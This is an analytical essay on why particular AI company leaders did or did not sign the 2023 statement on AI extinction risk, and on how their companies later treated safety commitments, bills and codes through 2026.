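A signature is evidence of worry only if worried people are more likely to sign than unworried ones. Suppose CAIS had invited 100 executives, half of them worried about extinction. The numbers here and in the table below are invented. If 60% of the worried executives and 20% of the others signed, the list would have 30 worried signers and 10 unworried ones. A signer picked at random would have a 75% chance of being worried, compared with 50% for a random invitee.

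Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the starting odds by the ratio of the two signing rates. Here the starting odds are 1 to 1 and the ratio is 60% divided by 20%, or 3, so the new odds are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

| What we observe | Worried executives who fit, out of 50 | Unworried executives who fit, out of 50 | Chance that such a person is worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the statement | 30 | 10 | 75% |
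| Signed, when a signature brings good press | 30 | 25 | 55% |
| Did not sign, and CAIS invited all 100 | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Did not sign, and CAIS invited only half of each group | 35 | 45 | 44% |
| Signed a text that halts their own company's work | 10 | 1 | 91% |

The ratio depends mostly on how many unworried people sign, and a statement that requires little of its signers does nothing to deter them. If half of the unworried executives had signed for the good press, a signature would have raised our estimate that an executive was worried only from 50% to 55%. The March letter required more, so signing it would have been much better evidence of worry. But most of the worried executives would have refused to sign it too, so a demanding text provides strong evidence about the few who sign and very little about the rest.

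We learn less from a missing name than from a signature when we don't know whom CAIS invited. In the invented case, absence lowers the chance that an executive is worried to 33% if everyone was invited, but only to 44% if half were. Because we don't know whether CAIS invited Apple, Amazon and Nvidia, we can learn less from their absence, whatever signing rates we assume.

The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. If we start at 90% for Altman because of his 2015 posts, and keep the signing rates of 60% and 20%, his signature raises the probability to about 96%. If we start at 20% for Horvitz because of what he said in 2009 and 2015, his signature raises it to 43%, a much larger shift that still leaves his worry less likely than not. For the people at the top of the list, most of our confidence comes from their old statements, and the signature adds a little.

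### Musk and Suleyman

Musk's absence is the hardest to explain by belief. He told students in October 2014 that with artificial intelligence "we are summoning the demon". In 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute and helped found OpenAI. He was also willing to sign open letters. He signed the pause letter in March 2023, and *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons* (Morris, 2017) lists him among 116 signers of a letter to the United Nations on autonomous weapons. The Next Web (2023) called him a "notable absentee" on 30 May 2023, and Hendrycks had said that CAIS invited him.

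Musk can't have stayed out because he disagreed with the statement, since he had said much stronger things himself. Nor had he fallen out with the organisers. Hendrycks became xAI's safety adviser within weeks, and had predicted in 2021 that Musk would rejoin "the fight to build safe advanced AI" in 2023, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*. Musk has given no public explanation. He may not have wanted his name beside Altman's, since he was building a rival to OpenAI, or he may have meant to sign and never got round to it.

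His absence weakens only half of the belief explanation. It shows that a worried executive could fail to sign, which is no surprise if four in ten would have, but it doesn't suggest that the people who did sign were unworried. Greg Brockman is a similar case. ControlAI quotes him warning in 2018 that AGI could cause rapid change and leave people in an undesirable world before they noticed where they were heading, yet his name is in neither stored copy of the list. Sundar Pichai may be another. He said in June 2025 that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", although we can't be sure he thought so two years earlier. Larry Page was reportedly indifferent to AI replacing humanity, so he would have had no reason to sign even though he believed it could happen.

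Mustafa Suleyman raises the opposite problem, because he signed and then seemed to take it back. He reportedly called existential risk a distraction in September 2023, less than four months after the statement. The wording is unconfirmed, and his meaning depends on it. If he meant that the danger was imaginary, he either changed his mind very quickly or had signed without believing in it, as Schneier did. If he meant that the debate was crowding out discussion of privacy or bias, he was making Zuckerberg's complaint, which is compatible with believing in the danger.

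The milder reading of his September 2023 remarks fits his record better. He signed the 2017 letter on autonomous weapons. ControlAI quotes him as saying in April 2024, when he was at Microsoft, that until people could prove the technology safe, "we shouldn’t be inventing it". In November 2025 he wrote that systems which can endlessly improve themselves and adopt their own purposes "must be avoided at all costs".

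### Why build something you fear?

Many people find the belief explanation absurd. They argue that if Altman thought superhuman AI might kill everyone, he would surely not have founded a company to build it.

The usual reason given for building AI despite fearing it is that someone will build it anyway, so it had better be someone careful. On this view, staying out leaves the work to people who are less afraid. Altman came close to saying this in his second post of 2015. He thought that what happened with the first superhuman system would be very important, and he expected a well-funded group to develop it, probably with some American involvement. Metz described OpenAI's original aim in similar terms, as creating superintelligence with safeguards to keep it under control.

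Whether the reply holds depends on how much a new competitor hurries everyone else. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of disaster is 10% if a careless company gets there first and 5% if a careful one does. A careful founder who joins the race with an even chance of winning lowers the overall risk from 10% to 7.5%. But the added competition may lead both companies to cut corners. If that raises the two figures to 14% and 7%, the overall risk is 10.5%, higher than if the founder had stayed out.

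Nobody can measure these quantities, so each founder has to guess, and each is likely to count their own company as the careful one. Altman, Hassabis, Dario Amodei and Musk have all run competing laboratories while warning about the danger. They can't all be right that the world is safer with their laboratory in the race, though they could all sincerely believe it.

Altman also gave a reason for building AI that doesn't fit well with the idea of getting there first. Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, an essay written around OpenAI's launch in late 2015, quotes him as expecting that "many, many AIs" would stop the occasional bad actor. He thought this safer than one AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. The essay objects that people on both sides were talking about who would "use" such a machine, as if it were a microwave. In February Altman had wanted regulation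 to speed up the good guys, a plan that calls for a careful leader with a long lead, but by December he wanted power spread among many systems with no leader. He may have changed his mind during the year, but both arguments supported somebody like Altman building AI, which is reason for some suspicion.

### Beliefs that suit the believer

A more serious objection, which proof of sincerity doesn't answer, is that the executives' interests may have shaped what they sincerely believe. People tend to examine unwelcome arguments more closely than welcome ones. A founder may find it easy to believe that AI is powerful enough to end the world, since that would make the founder's work the most important there is. The head of a profitable social network may find it just as easy to believe that the danger is a fantasy.

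Fox Business' *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks Elon Musk is Wrong on AI* applied this to their 2016 quarrel. Apart from Tesla's driver-assistance software, Musk's companies did not depend on artificial intelligence at the time. Facebook was using it to recognise faces, rank the news feed, filter spam and build chatbots, and had much to lose if Musk persuaded governments to regulate it. On this reading, Zuckerberg was relaxed about AI because worrying about it would have threatened Facebook's business.

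That explanation fits the two men but not the wider group. DeepMind worked only on AI and had far more to lose from its regulation than Facebook did, yet Legg and Hassabis worried more about AI than Zuckerberg did. Evidently, having a stake in AI doesn't determine what a person believes about it.

Another test is whether people keep a belief when their interests change. Musk warned about AI when he had no AI company, and went on warning after he founded xAI. In March 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz asked him about the prospect of robots annihilating humanity, he answered "20% likely, maybe 10%". The growth of xAI does not seem to have changed his mind. Altman and Amodei did soften their tone from late 2023, as their companies grew, which is what the objection predicts. But in October 2025, when Altman was already very rich, someone asked him whether he still thought superintelligence was the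 greatest threat to humanity's existence. He said "Yes", according to ControlAI. He mainly became less ready to raise the subject, which looks more like tact than a change of belief.

### Who founds an AI laboratory

The founders of AI laboratories were not a random sample of AI researchers. In 2011 Legg expected the serious study of AGI risk to "remain fringe" until people began to think that human-level AI might arrive in their lifetimes. In 2018 Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, told the Palm Springs conference that worrying about superintelligence was still "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. In such a field, hardly anyone would start a company to build general intelligence unless they already thought it possible, and people who think it possible are more likely to fear it.

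A last invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose there are 1,000 AI researchers in 2010, and only 50 expect human-level AI in their lifetime. Half of those 50 fear that it could cause extinction, as do 2% of the other 950. That makes 44 worried researchers, or 4.4% of the field. If only the 50 would ever found an AGI laboratory, half of the founders would be worried, about eleven times the rate among researchers in general. This would happen even if no founder lied or changed their beliefs to suit a business.

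In May 2023 Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, said he had met nobody in the leading laboratories who put the risk of "blowing up the planet" below 1%. He campaigned on the subject and may have talked mostly to people who shared his fears. Even so, we would expect such a remark if the founders had come through this filter.

Nadella and Pichai never went through this filter. Each rose to run a company that other people had founded, for reasons unrelated to whether superhuman machines were possible. This would explain why Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed while the heads of Microsoft and Google did not. It can't explain why Scott and Horvitz signed, since they had also built their careers at companies with older and broader businesses.

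## The explanation from company culture and personal networks

People often sign open letters because their friends are signing. The cultural explanation is that executives signed because signing was normal, expected or easy at their companies, and others stayed out because at theirs it would have been odd or awkward.

Culture is hard to tell apart from belief, since a workplace where everyone discusses extinction will both persuade its staff and make signing easy. To separate the two, suppose Pichai had spent the years up to 2023 running DeepMind while Hassabis ran Google's browser and phone software, and neither man's opinion of AI had changed. If belief decides who signs, Hassabis would still have signed and Pichai still wouldn't have, but if culture decides, Pichai would have signed.

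### How a workplace could produce a signature

Sociologists use the term imprinting to mean that organisations keep traits from the time of their founding. Arthur Stinchcombe described it in 1965, after noticing that industries still resembled the era in which they began. De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020) closely observed a social venture whose founders left soon after starting it, and studied how the remaining members, the new leaders and outside conditions changed the founders' imprint.

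Founders still ran OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in May 2023, so we can't separate the effect of an inherited habit of warning about AI from the influence of the current boss. DeepMind may eventually provide a test, because Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, during a restructuring that followed model delays and several prominent departures, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

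Another mechanism is imitation. In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) argued that organisations in the same field grow alike because of pressure from governments and other powerful bodies, copying among organisations that are unsure what to do, and the shared standards of a profession. The heads of AI companies in 2023 were unsure what to do, and many of their senior staff had the same scientific training.

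Haunschild and Miner's *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* (1997) examined how firms copied each other's choice of investment bank in 539 acquisitions made between 1988 and 1993. Firms copied choices that were common, that firms with particular traits had made, or that had turned out well. Uncertainty strengthened some copying of the first two kinds, but not copying based on outcomes. Nobody yet knew how signing the statement would turn out, so an undecided chief executive could only look at what similar people were doing. If laboratory heads watched each other and the heads of trillion-dollar companies watched each other, imitation would produce two camps even if their members privately agreed.

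The late signatures from leaders at OpenAI and Google, whose colleagues had already signed, are slight evidence of imitation, but those colleagues may simply have passed on the link.

The third mechanism is that people pass news and requests on to their contacts. The sociologist Mark Granovetter surveyed 282 American men about how they got their jobs and found that casual acquaintances had helped more than close friends, according to Stanford Report's *50 years on, Mark Granovetter’s ‘The Strength of Weak Ties’ is stronger* (2023). Acquaintances move in other circles and hear different news. Later experiments on 20 million LinkedIn users supported the finding, especially in the more digital industries. A request to sign a letter could spread the same way, and we know the text went from a few prominent scientists into the AI labs.

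To see how much this could matter, suppose, with invented numbers, that each contact who has the text has a 10% chance of forwarding it. Someone with 20 such contacts has an 88% chance of receiving it, because the chance that none of them sends it is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Someone with two such contacts has a 19% chance. If half of the people who receive the text sign it, 44% of the well-connected group will sign and about 10% of the others, even though both groups are equally worried. The public web form should have narrowed that gap after launch.

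### The people behind the laboratories

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have connected histories. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general intelligence, and they asked for an independent ethics board when they sold it to Google. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, Suleyman was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for that board. Google kept control. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reported from the same book that Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent again, and that lawyers and bankers spent three years trying to get Google to agree. Three years of effort against the owner's wishes is better evidence of a lasting founding culture than a company's stated values.

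OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders, who included Altman and Musk, wrote that they wanted to benefit humanity without needing to earn a financial return. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first. Agreeing to the 22-word extinction statement was a small step for its leaders compared with that promise. In 2021 seven people who had worked with OpenAI started Anthropic.

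Researchers also moved between the laboratories. Jan Leike, who signed as a team leader at OpenAI, had come from DeepMind, while Geoffrey Irving, who signed as a team leader at DeepMind, had come from OpenAI.

The laboratories shared funders too. Jaan Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round, which Dustin Moskovitz joined. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) about $5 million in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board for several years and is married to Daniela Amodei. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Karnofsky all signed the statement, as did four other Open Philanthropy staff and three people from Longview Philanthropy, according to CAIS.

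Much of this group overlaps with effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how effective altruists, people who study existential risk and AI safety researchers had merged into what they call an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined the community's web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They illustrate the result with an imaginary student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a university club, takes a job building language models to reduce the danger, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the forums.

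That explanation fits some of the younger signers well. It can't fully explain why Legg signed, because he was worrying about extinction before most of those clubs existed. The paper studies how a community maintains itself, so we can't tell from it whether any particular executive would have refused to sign without that community.

Other writers have been harsher. VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* quotes an anonymous biosecurity researcher who described the movement's funders in Washington as "an epic infiltration". Critics in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an article about the same funders, complained of the funders' close personal and financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The ties are real, but they don't show who influenced whom. Two years before OpenAI received its grant, Altman had already written that superhuman AI might end humanity,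 so he can't have adopted that view because of the money. More likely the funders chose laboratories whose leaders already shared their concern.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own institutions outside the universities and lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. People who mostly read each other's work can become too sure of it. If that happened here, the number of signatures from the labs is weaker evidence than it seems, because the signers didn't reach their opinions independently. This objection applies much less to the several hundred professors on the list, many of whom worked on philosophy, medicine or physics and had no connection with the forums.

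### Well-connected people who stayed out

Personal networks alone don't explain the signatures. Reid Hoffman isn't on the list, although he had pledged money to free DeepMind from Google, had sat on OpenAI's board until March 2023, had co-founded Inflection with Suleyman and was a director of Microsoft.

Zuckerberg also had close links to signers. Moskovitz was his Harvard roommate, and Adam D'Angelo, the OpenAI board member who signed, was a school friend and later Facebook's first chief technology officer. LeCun had worked under Hinton in Toronto in the 1980s. Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst had worked with Hinton at Google, but he told VentureBeat that he didn't share effective altruists' fears about the theft of model weights. Zuckerberg, LeCun and Frosst could all have got the statement's text within a day if they had wanted it.

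Company culture doesn't fully explain who signed. The week before the statement, Greg Brockman, Altman and Sutskever published a proposal, mentioned in Roose's article, for an international body to oversee superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Altman and Sutskever signed the statement, but Brockman's name isn't on the list, so signing was not compulsory even at OpenAI.

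Connections therefore seem to explain who had an easy opportunity to sign. They are much worse at explaining who took it.

### Meta's open laboratory

Facebook hired LeCun in December 2013 to start an AI research laboratory. He kept his professorship at New York University, and his researchers published their work and shared their code, much as academics do. Researchers in a laboratory like that tend to see secrecy as a bad habit. A warning about extinction raises the question of why anyone is allowed to publish instructions for building AI, so a Meta researcher who signed would have cast doubt on the open publishing that drew many colleagues there.

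The absence of Meta signatories on launch day suggests that something held people back. Hendrycks said that CAIS had asked "many" Meta employees, and none was on the list the next day. If CAIS asked 30 people and each had a 10% chance of signing, the chance that none would sign is 4%. If each had a 5% chance, it is 21%. But we don't know how many people CAIS asked, and colleagues who talk to each other don't decide independently. An instruction from management would produce the same result as a shared culture. So would LeCun's public mockery of the idea, since few junior researchers want to contradict their chief scientist in front of the press.

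Noam Brown helped build Cicero, Meta's system for playing the board game Diplomacy, and later appeared on the CAIS list as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Leaving Meta may have made it easier for him to sign, but he might have signed there too, and one person's case can't settle the question.

OpenAI's history makes the cultural account of Meta less convincing. OpenAI also started out open, and its founders encouraged researchers to publish and promised to share any patents. But in 2019 it initially held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, and by 2023 it was disclosing very little about how it had built GPT-4. Openness faded at OpenAI, which had begun to sell access to its models, but lasted at Meta, which earned its money from advertising and could afford to give models away. If a founding value survives mainly where it suits the business,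 commercial interest explains some of what the imprinting theory attributes to the founders.

### One owner, different signatures

Hassabis signed the statement and Pichai did not, although both work for Alphabet's shareholders. If rules on powerful models would have helped Alphabet, they would have helped it whichever of them signed, so the company's commercial interests don't fully explain the difference.

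Alphabet came to own DeepMind partly because of what DeepMind's founders cared about. According to the LessWrong review, Facebook offered them more money than Google did, but Hassabis judged that Zuckerberg didn't see AI as specially important. Had Hassabis taken the higher offer, Meta might now be the company whose AI chief signed the statement. The cultural difference between Alphabet and Meta on this issue is therefore a result of that 2014 acquisition as well as of what managers did afterwards.

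The 33 entries from Google DeepMind on the day after launch also came from two cultures, because Google had merged DeepMind with Google Brain only about six weeks earlier. Some of the 33 had spent their careers at Brain, which Google had never promised an ethics board. The merged unit was also under great pressure to compete. Around that time Hassabis told Mallaby that OpenAI and Microsoft had "literally parked the tanks on the lawn". He still signed the same statement as Altman, so rivalry didn't prevent DeepMind's leaders from joining competitors in a warning.

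At Microsoft, Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz signed and Nadella did not. The company's founding in 1975 as a seller of programming software can't explain the difference, since all three worked there. Profession explains it better. Horvitz had been president of the main association of AI researchers, and many of his peers were signing. Scott had pushed for Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI in 2019 and dealt with its researchers regularly. This fits the last of DiMaggio and Powell's mechanisms, in which people follow the standards of their field whoever employs them. It also fits the Google signers outside DeepMind, who came from the technical side too.

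The comparison can't separate the influence of profession from that of belief, though, because scientists may have signed either because their friends in other laboratories did or because they understood the technology well enough to be frightened. Hassabis and Pichai also had somewhat different interests. People judged Hassabis by his models and his science, and Pichai by the profits from search advertising, so a frightening headline could hurt Pichai more.

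Senior people at both Microsoft and Google signed under their job titles, so neither company had a general ban on signing. Nadella and Pichai may have been content to let their scientists speak about scientific dangers while they spoke to customers and investors. That would be an ordinary division of labour, and we could infer almost nothing from it about what either man thought.

### The duties of a listed company's chief executive

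Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Alphabet and Microsoft were publicly traded in 2023. American securities law forbids companies to mislead investors, and listed companies must describe their main risks in an annual report. Both Alphabet and Microsoft already mentioned AI in those reports, but as a possible source of lawsuits, ethical problems and damage to their reputation. If either chief executive had signed a statement about human extinction, shareholders suing the company could have cited it as evidence that the reports understated the risks.

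No law forbids signing, and a public warning might help a company's defence, since investors usually sue over dangers that executives hid. But a careful lawyer asked for an opinion overnight would probably have advised against signing, because it carries a small risk and brings the company no obvious benefit.

Moskovitz signed as chief executive of Asana, a software company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, so a public company's duties don't rule out signing. But Asana doesn't train frontier models, and Moskovitz held enough of its votes that other shareholders couldn't easily remove him. Musk, who runs Tesla, had warned about AI for years without legal trouble over it.

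The behaviour of people who had left such jobs gives some support to the idea that holding one discourages warnings. Bill Gates signed after leaving Microsoft's board. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in May 2023 that AI posed an "existential risk", by which he meant very many people harmed or killed, according to Lovely. His name isn't on the October 2024 copy of the list, but he said more in public than his successor did.

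Zuckerberg doesn't fit this pattern. He controls most of the votes at Meta, so investors could not have dismissed him for signing. He and Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and both could ignore their shareholders, but only Moskovitz signed. Legal caution and investor pressure plausibly explain why Nadella and Pichai, who were hired managers, didn't sign, but Zuckerberg's stated disagreement is a better explanation for why he didn't.

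### Twelve companies and three explanations

Only about a dozen companies are relevant, and for most of them the explanations from interest, belief and culture predict the same decision about signing. The table sorts twelve companies as of May 2023.

| Company | Sold closed frontier models | Chief had a record of worry about AI | Founder came from, or co-founded, DeepMind or OpenAI | Chief executive on the list |
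|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inflection AI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Not found |
| Google outside DeepMind, Microsoft | Yes | No | No | Not found |
| Meta, Cohere, Amazon, Apple | No | No | No | Not found |
| Stability AI | No | No | No | Yes |

The columns for worry and for founders are identical, so we can't tell from these companies whether belief or personal history mattered more.

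Commercial interest explains the signatures less well than founders' ties to DeepMind or OpenAI. Of the five companies that sold closed frontier models, three had a chief executive who signed. If the five signatures were distributed at random among the twelve companies, at least three would fall in that group 31% of the time. The five companies with founders from DeepMind or OpenAI have four signatures, and at least four would fall in that group by chance only 4.5% of the time.

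That figure depends heavily on a single case. If Suleyman had not signed, the list would have four chief executives, three of them from the five connected companies, and the figure would rise from 4.5% to 15%. The calculation also assumes that the shared trait was chosen before anyone saw who signed, and it is easy to find one afterward.

The companies aren't independent cases either. When the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs across hundreds of societies in 1888, the statistician Francis Galton objected that some of them might have inherited their customs from a common source. Ten societies that copied one ancestor are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Similarly, Anthropic came out of OpenAI, Inflection came partly out of DeepMind, and Musk helped start OpenAI because he was worried about DeepMind. The five connected companies may amount to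 two independent cases, or arguably one. The stronger we think the network is, the fewer independent cases we have for testing its effect.

Individuals would make a much better sample than companies. If CAIS published whom it invited and who declined, a researcher could compare worried and unworried staff at the same company, or the same person before and after changing jobs.

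## What the same companies signed and refused after 2023

Signing the statement in May 2023 carried almost no obligation or risk, so self-interest, belief and personal ties could each explain roughly the same list of signatories. Over the next three and a half years, governments and campaigners asked the same companies to support at least ten more texts. Some exposed a company to fines or lawsuits, and one called for it to give up its main project.

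A company that follows its commercial interest signs texts that burden it little or hurt its rivals more, and resists the rest. If belief matters, the companies whose heads signed in 2023 should accept more burdensome texts than the others do. If personal ties matter, the pattern should be nearly the same, except that a company should behave differently after it hires people from the other camp, as Meta did in 2025.

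Only individuals could sign the 2023 statement, but companies signed most of the later texts, so those texts are better evidence of what a company will accept and worse evidence of what its chief executive privately thinks.

### Promises without penalties

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about dangers, and to develop ways of marking AI-made content. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, which left Meta free to keep publishing the weights of its models. They faced no penalty for breaking these promises. Nick Clegg represented Meta, two days after he had played down warnings of existential risk on BBC radio.

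Cohere, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. Within fourteen months of the extinction statement, six companies with no leader on the CAIS list had signed a joint text on AI safety, so a general dislike of joint texts can't explain why their leaders stayed off the list. They may have objected to the word "extinction", or found it harder to refuse a president than a non-profit.

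Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on safety research and common safety practices for the most advanced models. Members contribute money and staff time. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All four founders had senior people on the CAIS list, which fits the explanation based on networks. They also all sold closed frontier models, which fits the explanation based on commercial interest.

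The AI Elections Accord of February 2024 dealt with a present harm, deceptive AI content about elections. The Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* includes Meta, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's signature fits Zuckerberg's earlier statement that companies should concentrate on harms like these. Cohere isn't on the list, although fake accounts had been Gomez's main worry in 2023.

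In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made commitments that look much more demanding. Each promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Meta, OpenAI and Google signed, along with companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, as TVC News noted. Musk's xAI also signed.

This was nominally a conditional version of the pause that most heads of AI companies had declined to support in March 2023, but each company chose its own limits and judged whether it had crossed them. Meta published its limits in February 2025 and said it would stop developing a model whose risk it judged critical. Its framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not a model that escapes human control. LeCun and Clegg had dismissed that danger in 2023, so Meta's choice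 seems to reflect its leaders' beliefs more than a general dislike of safety rules.

### Two bills in California

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, the first of these texts that would have had legal force. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and pay for outside audits. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 statement, co-sponsored the bill through its campaigning arm.

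Meta opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, arguing that it would make developers liable for what strangers did with open models. Google opposed it too. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the federal government should regulate frontier models, not individual states. In July, Anthropic asked for amendments, including one to stop the state from punishing a company before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted several of them, and Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Elon Musk supported the bill, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter in favour of it. Newsom vetoed it in September.

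If regulatory capture had motivated the 2023 signers, this bill should have appealed to OpenAI and Google. It spared small companies and created an awkward legal risk for Meta's open models. Yet both companies opposed it, as Meta did. They may have been holding out for a federal law that they could shape more easily and that would have saved them from fifty different sets of rules. But OpenAI had also tried to lighten the EU's AI Act, and the two cases suggest that it mainly wanted fewer duties.

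Belief in extinction risk predicts positions on the bill only a little better. Of the four laboratory heads with a long record of worry, Amodei and Musk backed the bill, while Altman's company and Hassabis's parent company opposed it. Someone can fear extinction and still think a particular bill is bad. The bill would have cost xAI money, but Musk was also suing OpenAI at the time and may not have minded the trouble it would cause OpenAI.

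Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold for large developers. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked him to treat companies as compliant if they had made agreements with federal or European authorities. Meta called the law a positive step after it passed.

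Anthropic's endorsement of the law is weaker evidence of belief than its support for SB 1047, because the company already published most of what the law requires. The new duties are a small burden for Anthropic and might be a larger one for a less open rival.

### The European code that Meta declined

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. Signing it gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, makers of the most powerful models must assess several major risks, including loss of human control. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed.

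Joel Kaplan, who had succeeded Clegg at Meta, announced on 18 July that the company would not sign the code. He said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", that the code created legal uncertainty and that it went far beyond the Act. Meta still had to obey the Act, so it avoided only the code's additional promises, and it could expect closer questioning from the Commission.

xAI signed the safety chapter and declined the other two. Meta could have done the same. Its refusal of the safety chapter is therefore more informative than Kaplan's general complaint, because copyright and transparency can't explain it. Mistral, a French company that had built its reputation on open-weight models, accepted all three chapters, so publishing weights did not make the code impossible to sign either. What remains is Meta's wish to avoid outside supervision, its leaders' doubts about the danger,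 or both.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a much more demanding statement on 22 October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed. The ban would have halted, perhaps permanently, the main project of any company whose stated aim was to build superintelligence.

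Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) found that no leader of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind had signed the statement, though six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had. It found no signatories from Meta, xAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek. The only chief executive it found to have signed was Peng Zhang of Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models that had signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu AI.

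The narrow commercial explanation fits Zhang as poorly as it fit Mostaque in 2023. But a ban, like the pause of March 2023, would have given a company behind the frontier time to catch up, so he had a possible commercial motive too.

Altman's absence is more telling, since he reaffirmed his fear of superintelligence that same month. That fear was enough for him to sign a statement in 2023 that required nothing of him, but not one that would have stopped his own company. The staff who did sign were asking their employers to abandon the goal they worked on, which is much stronger evidence of worry than signing the CAIS statement.

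Some of OpenAI's senior researchers supported a narrower proposal to limit particular uses of AI, which would let the company keep building it. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, issued a month earlier by another group of campaigners, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a few things that AI must never do. Its signatories included Wojciech Zaremba, who had also joined the CAIS list late; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind. The call's *Individual Signatories* list also includes people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

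### Washington and Paris in the autumn of 2026

On 29 September 2026 the heads of the largest American AI companies met President Trump and signed an accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Huang and Musk as signers. Their companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*.

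Of these six executives, only Amodei is on the CAIS list. Huang signed in 2026 even though he had said he never worried about AI. Accepting an outside auditor is a bigger concession than signing a statement on a web page, so the size of the concession can't by itself explain why the other five signed in 2026 and not in 2023. The difference was who asked and what the companies risked by refusing. A company that needs permits for data centres and wants to avoid a stricter law has good reasons not to be the one missing from a photograph with the president.

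Six weeks later, on 9 November, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the signing of the Paris Call. Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The French presidency's text, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), lists the Seoul commitments among its foundations. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the text set no common limits on risk and that a French safety group complained it was too weak.

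OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Declaration. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Published lists of the other signers differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments and nine companies, while Stanciuc counted six governments and ten companies, including Sakana AI of Japan, which the first list omits. Cohere and Hugging Face are on both lists.

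Those two names are surprising, since no leader of either company signed in 2023 and Gomez of Cohere had dismissed the whole debate. The Paris text lists "loss of control" among the risks of advanced models, but it also mentions cyberattacks and misuse. A company can support all of that without expecting extinction.

The shutdown promise covers only operations within a developer's control, so companies that publish weights could sign without recalling copies that other people had downloaded. The text also includes praise for the benefits of open-weight development. Meta therefore can't have stayed out simply to protect open models. Google sells its best models without releasing their weights and signed the European code, but it still stayed out, for reasons that are unclear. Hassabis, the most prominent Google signer of 2023, had stepped down as head of Google DeepMind that August, which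 may have left the decision more with people who had never signed anything about extinction.

### The results side by side

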